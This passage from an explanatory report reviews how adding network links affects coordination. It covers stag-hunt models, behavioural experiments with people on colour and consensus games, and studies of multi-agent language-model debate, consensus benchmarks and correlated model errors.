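At P = 3, this share is 87.5% with four neighbours but only 58% with 19. If people instead received the average payoff from their neighbours plus the same bonus, extra links would not change the share.

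### One revision at a time

When two agents revise at the same moment, each can respond to an action the other is about to change. Suppose two linked robots with θ = 0.3 and β = 5 always revise together, and one is working while the other is idle. The working robot sees an idle partner and usually stops, while the idle robot sees a working partner and usually starts. They swap actions 79% of the time, which leaves them just as uncoordinated as before.

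| Two linked robots | One revises at a time | Both revise at once |
|---|---|---|
| Both work | 84% | 74% |
| They differ | 5% | 24% |
| Both idle | 11% | 2% |

Penna and Viennot note in *Independent Lazy Better-Response Dynamics on Network Games* (2016) that when several agents move at once, logit choice no longer leads to the highest potential in some potential games. But in the robots' game, links still help when every robot revises in every round. A doubled network represents this case. It has two copies of the group, one for current actions and one for next actions, and links each robot's current copy to the next copies of its neighbours. The long-run probabilities of consecutive pairs of joint choices follow the usual exponential formula on this network.

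Adding a link to the original network adds two links to the doubled network. As in the one-at-a-time model, adding links to the doubled network never lowers the probability that all agents in a chosen set take the correct action. The robots' current copies are one such set, so adding links to the original network cannot lower the probability of success. That probability may be lower than in the one-at-a-time model, as it is for the two robots.

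Simultaneous revision creates a different problem for dense networks because they can take longer to settle. Penna and Viennot studied agents who never err and who choose between two equally good actions. In each round, each agent becomes active with some probability, independently of the others. They proved that the group settles quickly if that probability is somewhat below 1 divided by the largest degree in the network. If agents ignore their degree when deciding how often to revise, settling can take exponentially long.

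For 20 agents on a ring, this condition allows each agent to revise in almost half of all rounds, so the group makes nearly ten revisions per round. On the complete network, each may revise in fewer than one round in 19, so the group makes only about one revision per round. Extra messages can relax the limit. If agents first announce that they want to switch, each can set its probability by the number of neighbours who disagree with it and also want to switch. The time that Penna and Viennot guarantee then no longer grows with the largest degree.

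## Experiments with people coordinating on networks

People may not follow the logit rule, and unlike the robots they can plan ahead, so experiments are needed to find out whether links help them. Many such experiments are colour games in which each participant controls one position in a network, sees only the colours their neighbours have chosen, and can change colour until the group succeeds or time runs out.

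### More links when preferences clash

McCubbins, Paturi and Weller (2009), in *Connected Coordination*, ran 104 trials with four groups of 16 people on five networks. Each person had two colours to choose from and had to end up with a different colour from every neighbour. If the whole group managed this within three minutes, everyone earned $1. In 85 of the trials, one colour also carried a bonus of $1 to $4 for anyone who ended up with it.

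On these networks, this task is equivalent to the robots' task, even though it asks neighbours to differ rather than agree. If the people round a ring are numbered from 1 to 16 and the names of the two colours are swapped for everyone with an even number, neighbours who differed under the old names now match, so the group is trying to agree. This relabelling works on any network whose members can be split into two sides with links only between the sides, and all five networks were of this kind. After the swap, the bonus gives neighbours conflicting incentives, because one side earns more if everyone agrees on one colour and the other side earns more if everyone agrees on the other.

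Without a bonus, groups solved 18 of 19 trials, in 31 seconds on average. With one, they solved 36 of 85, and only 6 of 24 when the bonus was $4. Links helped most in these harder trials. The table uses the paper's statistical model of solution times to show how likely an unfinished group was to finish at any moment, compared with a group on the best-connected network with the same bonus:

| Network of 16 | Links per person | $1 bonus | $4 bonus |
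|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Two rings of eight joined by one link | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Ring with six links across it | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Two rings of eight joined by eight links | 3 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Ring with two highly linked leaders | 3.6 | 1 | 1 |

The network with links across the ring and the network with leaders both add links to the plain ring, and the two rings joined by eight links have seven more than the same rings joined by one. The link-addition theorem concerns these comparisons, and in each, groups finished faster with the extra links. But with a $1 bonus, groups finished soonest on the network where everyone had exactly three links, even though the network with leaders had more links. These figures are rough because the 104 trials covered five networks and five bonus levels, or about four trials per combination.

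Group size never changed, and pay depended on the whole group's success, not on how many links a person had. The links therefore can't have helped by raising the stakes of each choice, as they do for the robots. They let people see more of what others were doing. McCubbins and Weller (2020), in *Coordination, Communication, and Information*, found that coordination was easier when people had more links and when they knew more about the network's structure. Highly linked members helped only if the others knew enough to identify them.

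Players in games like these can change colour without penalty, whereas a robot incurs a penalty if it starts work too early. Enemark, McCubbins and Weller (2011) found in *Coordinated Cooperation* that groups took significantly longer to coordinate when actions were costly.

### The same number of links, arranged differently

Kearns, Judd and colleagues (2009), in *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks*, kept the number of links almost constant, at about 101, and varied only their arrangement. In 81 games, 36 students, each linked to 5.6 others on average, had one minute to agree unanimously on red or blue. A student might earn $1.25 for one colour and $0.75 for the other, or $1.50 and $0.50, but nobody earned anything without unanimity. The students agreed in 55 games, after 44 seconds on average.

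In 54 of the games, half the students preferred red and half preferred blue. Groups agreed in 14 of 18 games when most links ran between the two factions, but in only 17 of 36 when links were balanced or mostly stayed within a faction. Kearns and colleagues think people who could see opposition tried their less preferred colour sooner.

The shape of the network mattered too. Groups succeeded in 11 of 27 games when links were placed purely at random, and in 20 of 27 under preferential attachment, in which new members tend to link to those who already have many links. This produces a few hubs and many people with few links. The robots usually do better when they have similar numbers of links, but they all have the same goal. The students had to agree on whose preference would win, and the students who were hubs could settle that.

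In the other 27 games, a minority of 6, 9 or 14 students, placed at the best-linked positions, preferred one colour, and everyone else preferred the other. Hubs made agreement easier, but in all 24 games that ended in unanimity, the group chose the minority's colour.

In *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus*, Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik (2010) removed the conflict of preferences. Another 36 students had three minutes to agree on any one of nine colours, for $2 each. The starting network was a chain of six teams of six, with all members of a team linked to each other and a single link joining each team to the next. Judd and colleagues then randomly rewired a growing share of the links, keeping the total number the same.

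Students agreed in 17 of 18 games, and did so significantly faster on the more random networks. On the clustered networks, each team soon agreed internally, leaving two or three colours in competition for the rest of the game. The person who connected one team to another had five neighbours inside the team and at most two outside it, so once the team agreed, that person had little reason to switch. The robots' two teams of nine had the same kind of bottleneck.

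Montanari and Saberi found that random links can slow a group down and local ones speed it up when a better action is spreading through a group that has settled on a worse one. A compact cluster protects the people who have switched to the better action while they are few. The students' results seem to contradict this finding, but in their game no colour was better than another, and compact clusters protected every team's colour equally.

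Linking subgroups through their leaders may not remove such a bottleneck. A later study's title states its finding: *Bringing leaders of network subgroups closer together does not facilitate consensus*.

### Why differing is not the same as matching

Swapping colour names turns differing into matching only if there are two colours and the network splits into two sides. With three colours, extra links affect the two tasks in different ways. For four people, the numbers of solutions are:

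| Network | Everyone matches | All neighbours differ |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 3 | 18 |
| Ring with one link across | 3 | 6 |
| Complete | 3 | 0 |

In *Good Edge, Bad Edge*, Enemark, McCubbins and colleagues say that constraining links, which reduce the number of solutions, make coordination harder, while redundant links, which don't, make it easier. Any link added to a connected network is redundant if the task is for everyone to make the same choice, but it can rule out many solutions if neighbours must choose differently.

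Even with the number of links fixed, making the links more random affects the two tasks in opposite ways. Judd and colleagues had the same students play a second game on the same 18 networks, in which neighbours had to choose different colours. The students solved it every time, but took longer as the links became more random. Separate teams can each solve their own part of this task with little regard for the others, whereas in a matching task separate solutions cause trouble. In simulations, a simple rule in which each person picks the colour with the fewest immediate conflicts reproduced both trends.

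This distinction limits what we can conclude about the robots from the best-known experiment on noise. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (2017), Shirado and Christakis recruited 4,000 people online for 230 games on networks of 20. Each player chose one of three colours, and the group had five minutes to reach a state where no two neighbours matched. Members earned more the faster their group finished.

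Groups often got stuck even though each member was doing as well as possible. Suppose two neighbours are both green, and each also has an orange neighbour and a purple one. If either changes colour, they only swap one conflict for another. Somebody has to make a move that looks bad before the group can solve the whole problem.

In 180 of the games, three bots took the place of three people. A bot reconsidered every 1.5 seconds and chose the colour that minimised its conflicts, except that with a probability of 0%, 10% or 30% it picked a colour at random. The bots sat at the three best-linked positions, the three worst-linked ones or random ones. Of these nine combinations, only bots with 10% noise at the best-linked positions made a significant difference:

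| | Games solved | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 20 of 30 | 232 seconds |
| Three central bots with 10% noise | 17 of 20 | 103 seconds |

The gain is mainly in speed, because the difference between 17 of 20 and 20 of 30 could easily be due to chance. The speed result has a P value of 0.015. Chance alone would produce at least one result that strong in about one of every eight sets of nine independent comparisons, but a test across all the conditions also found a difference.

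The pattern of conflicts supports the explanation. Central bots with no noise reduced the number of conflicts but made the unresolvable ones last longer. Those with 30% noise shortened the unresolvable conflicts but created more conflicts overall. Those with 10% noise reduced both the number of conflicts and the length of the unresolvable ones, even between people who had no link to a bot. The bots did about as well as three positions that Shirado and Christakis fixed in advance at colours from a known solution. In a further experiment with 340 participants, telling people that they were playing with bots made no detectable difference.

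A little noise also lets robots on a ring escape a wrong agreement. But three noisy bots were not enough to achieve this in the complete network of 20 at θ = 0.3, where each robot needs six working neighbours before joining becomes its better option.

### Stag hunts on circles and lattices

Colour games seldom have the safe, lower-paying option that makes the stag hunt difficult. Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser (2000), in *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, had students at Karlsruhe play a stag hunt for 20 rounds. With each neighbour, the safe action paid 80 points if the neighbour also played safe and 60 if not. The risky action paid 90 if the neighbour also took the risk and 10 if not. Compared with playing safe, taking the risk therefore gains 30 points if the neighbour does the same and loses 70 if not, which corresponds to θ = 0.7. One hundred points were worth one German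 mark.

Each student's payoff was the average over neighbours, so extra links did not raise the stakes. Eight groups played on each network:

| Network | People | Neighbours each | Risky, better-paying choices | Groups that ever all chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed group | 3 | 2 | 88% | 8 of 8 |
| Circle | 8 | 2 | 72% | 5 of 8 |
| Circle | 16 | 4 | 66% | 4 of 8 |
| Lattice | 16 | 4 | 39% | 1 of 8 |

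The safe action is correct at θ = 0.7 under the definition in the robots' model, so the closed groups were nearly always wrong by that definition, but they earned the most per round.

Going from two neighbours to four on the circle made no reliable difference over the 20 rounds, but the circle also doubled in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of links. Comparing the closed group of three with the small circle of eight doesn't isolate it either, because each person has two neighbours in both. The difference between these two groups was not statistically reliable when a student's payoff depended on the average result with their neighbours, but it was large and reliable when the payoff depended on the worst result with any neighbour. Students then chose the better-paying action 85% of the time in closed groups and 25% of the time on the circle.

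Comparing the larger circle with the lattice is the cleanest test, because group size, the number of links, payoffs and instructions were identical. Students knew how many neighbours they had, but not the shape of the network. The large gap in the table therefore comes from the arrangement of the links. Half of the possible links between a person's neighbours exist on the circle, while none exist on this lattice.

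Simple best responses don't explain the gap. Under them, two adjacent rows of a lattice can keep taking the risk while everyone else plays safe, because each person in those rows has three risk-taking neighbours out of four. On the circle, the person at each end of a block of risk-takers has only two risk-taking neighbours, so the block shrinks. Yet no group on the lattice settled into such a division. Even after three of their four neighbours had just taken the risk, students played safe 21% of the time on the lattice and 9% on the circle.

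Students also took risks that lowered their payoff in the current round. In the closed groups with average payoffs, students who had just seen one neighbour take the risk and the other play safe took the risk 70% of the time, although playing safe would have earned them 70 points instead of 50. On the small circle, this rate fell from 60% in the first ten rounds to 40% in the last ten. Berninghaus and colleagues suggest that students were optimistic or were trying to lead the group to the better outcome while enough rounds remained to benefit from it.

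Other stag-hunt experiments also suggest that the pattern of links matters. Cassar (2007), in *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks*, found that people tended towards the better-paying outcome on all three types of network, but chose it significantly more often on small-world ones.

In *Experimental Games on Networks*, Charness, Feri and colleagues (2014) studied connectivity and clustering in networks of five and 20 people. Each person chose whether to be active, and activity paid more when more neighbours were active. People were more likely to choose the efficient outcome in better-connected and more clustered networks. But better connections also raised the payoff from the efficient outcome and didn't change the payoff from staying inactive, so the experiment can't separate the effect of links from the effect of money.

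In that game, a link to an inactive neighbour changed nobody's payoff, whereas a working robot loses θ for each idle neighbour. Charness and colleagues also found that people moved towards the safer outcome when they were unsure which network they were on, even if the uncertainty was very small. An engineer who adds links to a human team may therefore do well to tell its members.

### When each person has only a clue

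In the stag hunts and most colour games, people were uncertain only about what others would do. Brocas and Carrillo (2025), in *Local Signals, Global Stakes*, added uncertainty about which action was correct. They formed groups of 10, 15 or 20 from 415 high school students and 265 undergraduates in Los Angeles. In each round, the computer picked red or blue, gave 60% of the group a correct clue and the rest a wrong one. Everyone earned 50 cents if the whole group chose the correct colour at the same moment within the time limit of 60 to 90 seconds, depending on group size, and nothing otherwise.

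Everybody had the same interests, yet many groups failed:

| Group | Many neighbours, wrong clues spread out | Few neighbours, wrong clues bunched together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 high school students | 36% | 13% |
| 15 high school students | 23% | 21% |
| 10 undergraduates | 88% | 63% |
| 15 undergraduates | 79% | 68% |
| 20 undergraduates | 45% | 5% |

The differences within the groups of 15 could be due to chance. Each group played with many and with few neighbours, and with both arrangements of clues, so Brocas and Carrillo could vary links separately from group size, pay and the quality of information. In their regression, having fewer neighbours reliably lowered success only among the high school students, although the paper's summary attributes lower success to both fewer links and bunched clues. For a group of ten high school students in the easier arrangement, the estimates imply a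 fall in success from 32% to 22%. Among undergraduates, the corresponding fall was from 90% to 88%, well within the margin of error, and bunched clues lowered their success instead.

Wrong clues do more harm when they are bunched because pockets of agreement form. In one example from the paper, 20 people form four clusters, two choosing red and two choosing blue. Sixteen of the 20 see nobody who disagrees with them. The other four each see one neighbour who disagrees and two who agree, so following the local majority would not break the deadlock.

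Undergraduates escaped such deadlocks more often than high school students because they switched more. In groups of ten, everyone agreed on the wrong colour and then left it in 32% of undergraduate rounds and 18% of high school rounds. Groups stayed on the wrong colour in 1% of undergraduate rounds and 8% of high school rounds. A running clock helped, because people whose neighbours all agreed with them could infer from it that something was still wrong.

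### Accuracy, speed and the better-paying action

The experiments apply different standards of success, which is one reason why their results don't simply add up to a verdict on links:

| What the experiment tests | Evidence | Effect of links |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a group succeeds before a deadline | McCubbins and colleagues; Kearns and colleagues; Brocas and Carrillo | More links help if preferences clash strongly, and help some groups with noisy clues; links between factions also help |
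| How quickly it succeeds | McCubbins and colleagues; Judd and colleagues | More links, or more random ones, speed up matching |
| Whether people choose the better-paying action | Berninghaus and colleagues; Cassar; Charness and colleagues | Arrangement matters; the effect of number is unclear |

Shirado and Christakis belong with the tests of speed, but they varied noise and the position of bots, not the number of links.

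None of these experiments measures the success probability in the link-addition theorem. The colour games ended as soon as the whole group succeeded, so their success rate is the chance that the hitting time is shorter than the deadline. A group counts as successful even if it would have left that state a second later. The stag hunts at Karlsruhe continued after groups agreed, but only for 20 rounds.

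These experiments also leave the main objection to dense networks largely untested. In the larger groups in the colour games, people were linked to few of the others, on average at most 3.6 out of 15 for McCubbins and colleagues and about 5.6 out of 35 for Kearns and colleagues. To find out whether people get trapped as the robots do, an experimenter would need to start a large group on the worse action, vary the links from a ring to a complete network, and keep the game running after the group first succeeds.

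## What happens in groups of AI agents

Wang and colleagues include AI agents among the decision-makers their model could describe. Many AI agents today are large language models that receive a task as text, exchange messages and act on what they read. No published experiment appears to have tested the link-addition theorem on them. Such an experiment would put the agents in a stag hunt, add links one by one and record how often all of them choose correctly. Researchers who varied the links in other tasks have found that dense networks tend to help when agents only have to agree, but that extra links make little consistent difference when agents answer questions that have a right answer.

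### Agreeing on a common choice

Groups of AI agents can reach agreement without exchanging messages. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly drew two agents at random from a group of 24. Each agent picked a letter from a list of ten, gained points if its partner picked the same letter and lost points if not. It could see its last five encounters, but its instructions didn't mention a larger group. With Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the whole group settled on one letter by round 15. Groups of up to 200 also agreed in a similar number of rounds.

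Any agent could meet any other, so the network was in effect complete, and the experiment doesn't show what fewer links would do. The reward was the same for every letter, which corresponds to θ = 1/2, so robots would have ended up on each letter equally often. The language models instead favoured certain letters, even when an agent with no history had no measurable preference between the two on offer. The bias came from how agents responded to their own histories. In one test, after two mismatches in a particular order, they chose M 85% of the time, but after the mirror-image history they chose Q only 45% of the time. Links between such agents could therefore strengthen a preference that came from neither the rewards nor the designer.

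*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tests teams of agents that can write messages, but only to their neighbours. After a fixed number of rounds, each agent gives a final answer. In the consensus test, each agent must choose 0 or 1, and the team fails if even one agent differs from the rest, as in the theorem. On networks of 4 to 16 agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time and Llama 4 Scout 67% of the time. A test in which neighbours must join different groups was harder, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved it 62% of the time. Some teams failed because they agreed on a strategy too late, or because agents followed a plan without telling their neighbours. With 100 agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash failed almost every time on all five of the benchmark's tests. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better in larger groups.

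*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) compared networks of 4 to 100 agents on the same tests, with the same model and instructions. Only the complete network reached consensus consistently. With 100 agents, it also used the fewest tokens (the word fragments providers charge for), at 2.6 million compared with 5.7 to 18.3 million for three kinds of sparser network.

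The result is in the direction the theorem predicts, but the number of rounds varied along with the links. Each network ran for 2D + 1 rounds, where D is the largest number of links a message must cross to get from one agent to another. The complete network therefore had three rounds and the sparser ones had 11 to 19, which accounts for much of the difference in cost. The sparser networks failed despite the extra rounds. But each configuration ran only once, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had always reached consensus on the same three kinds of network with up to 16 agents, so a capable model doesn't need every link.

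A complete network makes agreement easy because after one exchange all the agents have seen the same list of choices. If they all adopt the most common choice, they agree at once. On a ring of 16 agents, a message needs eight rounds to reach the agent on the opposite side.

Seeing everyone is less useful when agents don't all have to do the same thing. In a test where they had to form pairs, 50 agents on the complete network scored 0.24 out of 1, compared with 0.68 on a sparser network with a few hubs. Here too the number of rounds differed, with three on the complete network and 11 on the sparser one.

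### Answering questions correctly

Most experiments on accuracy use multi-agent debate. Several agents answer a question separately, read some of the others' answers and revise their own. After a few rounds, a majority vote decides. Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, came closest to testing whether every increase in links helps. They gave six agents the same initial answers on four regular networks, so that only the links differed. The agents were copies of GPT-3.5, or of GPT-4o for questions with images:

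| Links per agent | Algebra problems (MATH) | School maths (GSM8K) | Maths with images (MathVista) | Input tokens saved on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (ring) | 66.0% | 84.5% | 59.4% | 41.5% |
| 3 | 63.0% | 86.5% | 55.4% | 29.2% |
| 4 | 67.5% | 83.5% | 57.8% | 14.6% |
| 5 (complete) | 64.0% | 84.5% | 58.2% | – |

Accuracy neither rises nor falls steadily with the number of links on any of the three benchmarks. Each experiment used 100 questions, so even the largest gaps in accuracy amount to four or five questions. The token savings are much clearer.

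Debate itself may add little. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared it with a simple majority vote on the agents' initial answers. They used five copies of one small model at a time and averaged the results over seven benchmarks:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Complete network, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
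| Complete network, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Sparse network, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Sparse network, 5 rounds | 71.6% | 67.5% |
| One central agent, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| One central agent, 5 rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |

The complete and sparse networks are within about one percentage point of each other in accuracy, and the vote is more accurate than both. Routing everything through one central agent is less accurate than using a single agent alone.

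Choi and colleagues explain the weak effect of debate with a model in which each agent adds the answers it reads to its existing beliefs. Suppose an agent has 6 units of belief in the right answer and 4 in a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It reads five answers from agents with the same beliefs and adds one unit for each. On average three of the five are right, so its beliefs become 9 and 6, and it is still right 60% of the time. More links don't change this, because reading more answers of the same average quality doesn't change the average belief. A vote among five such agents before any debate would be right 68% of the time. In the robots' game, by contrast, payoffs bias every agent towards the correct action, and each link strengthens that bias.

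The arrangement of links seems to matter little too. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, had each of eight agents read two others' answers per round. In the first design, a ring, each agent always read the same two neighbours. In the second, one of the two changed every round, and in the third, both did. With GPT-4o-mini, the three designs averaged 76.3%, 77.1% and 76.9% accuracy over five benchmarks. Stopping the third design after three rounds instead of 14 gave 77.3% and cut token use from about 57,000 per question to 12,000. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a much newer model, three rounds did better than 14 on all three benchmarks tried.

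A moderate number of links may be best for work that agents build up in stages. In *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), GPT-3.5 agents passed drafts to others to refine. Average quality across tests of knowledge, programming, software development and writing was 0.608 for a chain of agents and 0.632 when every pair had a link. Randomly removing links from the complete network raised the score to 0.652 and cut the time by about half. However, the chain did best on software development and a tree did best on writing. Drafts travelled only one way along each link, whereas the theorem's links are two-way.

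*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) also found that the best structure depends on the task, and that teams did worse when their coordination didn't suit it. The study compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with standardised tools, prompts and computing budgets.

A newer comparison found better results for dense networks. In *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?*, Das and Roy (2026) gave the same agents the same initial answers on five networks. Accuracy rose on all five, most on the complete network and in a hierarchy, and more gradually on the ring and a sparse network, though the margins of error overlapped considerably. A hierarchy normally has far fewer links than a complete network but also did well, which suggests that the number of links was not the main cause of the larger gains.

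### Mistakes that models share

Voting and debate work best against errors that agents don't share, but even different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models and found that when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The rate was higher for pairs from the same company and for more accurate models.

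*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. On seven of those 160, at least 36 models picked the same answer out of nine wrong options.

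These percentages leave out the questions that models get right, so they don't measure the correlation that limits the value of pooled estimates. The experiment by Choi and colleagues measures this correlation more directly for copies of one model. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent was right 81% of the time and a vote among five was right 99% of the time. On professional medicine, a single agent was right 78.7% of the time and the vote 79.4%. If the errors had been independent, the vote on medicine would have been right at least 93% of the time. The arithmetic errors varied from one attempt to the next, so the vote corrected most of them, but on medicine the copies mostly failed on the same questions.

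Copies of the same model can share habits as well as errors. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, 16 copies of the model gpt-oss-120b played the game in which Mason and Watts had people search a map for oil. The agents chose the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of their 7,680 first moves, so a group usually learned about only one location from its first 16 moves. Adding one sentence that told the agents to start at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points out of 100. By comparison, the best and worst of eight networks, all with three links per agent, differed by less than 3 points. Shorter paths between agents helped reliably only when the agents had the random-start instruction.

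The same kind of habit helps when agents have to choose the same answer. When Ashery and colleagues let agents pick any letter of the alphabet, nearly all of them began with A, and the group always settled on it. Network links add little when agents would agree without them.

### What a link does between language models

The theorem depends on the payoff that each link adds in the stag hunt. Links in a debate add text instead, and an agent loses nothing by disagreeing with what it reads. But the text is a burden, because models can take in only a limited amount at once. On a complete network of n agents, each agent reads n − 1 answers per round, so the group reads n(n − 1), which is 30 answers for six agents and 9,900 for 100. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* suggests that very dense networks did worse than random ones because they overloaded agents with information.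 In the paper's complete network, the last agent's reading would grow with n² if agents passed on whole conversations, but it grows in proportion to n when they pass on only the finished drafts.

Agents also follow their neighbours for reasons unrelated to payoffs. Grötschla and colleagues found that agents generally accepted what neighbours told them, including false claims about the shape of the network. In the map search, the agents that started at the centre copied a neighbour's position in 77% of their later moves, compared with 54% for people. However, the agents' copying was much less closely related to their scores than people's was.

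Das and Roy found that agents gave the same evidence more weight when it came from a high-status agent, especially if the evidence was weak or wrong. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, giving the most influence to the most capable agents raised accuracy by 5.0 percentage points, and giving it to the least capable lowered accuracy by 5.4. That loss became a gain of 1.0 when agents were made to discount influential sources that the evidence contradicted. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) has a theoretical result similar to Golub and Jackson's. In its model, collective accuracy depends on how evenly the agents' initial answers count towards the final one, and it is highest only if all agents have equal degrees.

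Raising β makes a robot more accurate, but lowering a language model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words, only makes the model more consistent. Temperature appears in its formula where the inverse of β would, and both formulas have the same exponential form, but temperature acts on the model's own scores for possible words, not on payoffs. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 60% of the time. At 0.5 it is wrong 69% of the time, and close to 0 it is almost always wrong.

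Temperature may also help explain why Li and colleagues found debate more accurate than voting, while Choi and colleagues did not. Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0.25 for the two benchmarks without images. A lower temperature makes separate answers more alike, so voting can correct fewer errors. On the algebra problems, voting on separate answers scored 60%, lower than all four debate networks.

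A designer can measure how agents respond to their neighbours instead of assuming the logit rule. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, studied agents that decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of their contacts had shared it. An agent's response depended on the post and on how many contacts the agent had, even when the same fraction of them had shared it. The number of contacts also matters for robots whose payoffs add up over links. Predictions that ignored this number were wrong about how posts spread, and more so on networks where the number of links varied more between agents. Predictions from responses measured in context matched full simulations, including their tipping points. Similar measurements on a joint task would let an engineer calculate whether another link helps a particular team.
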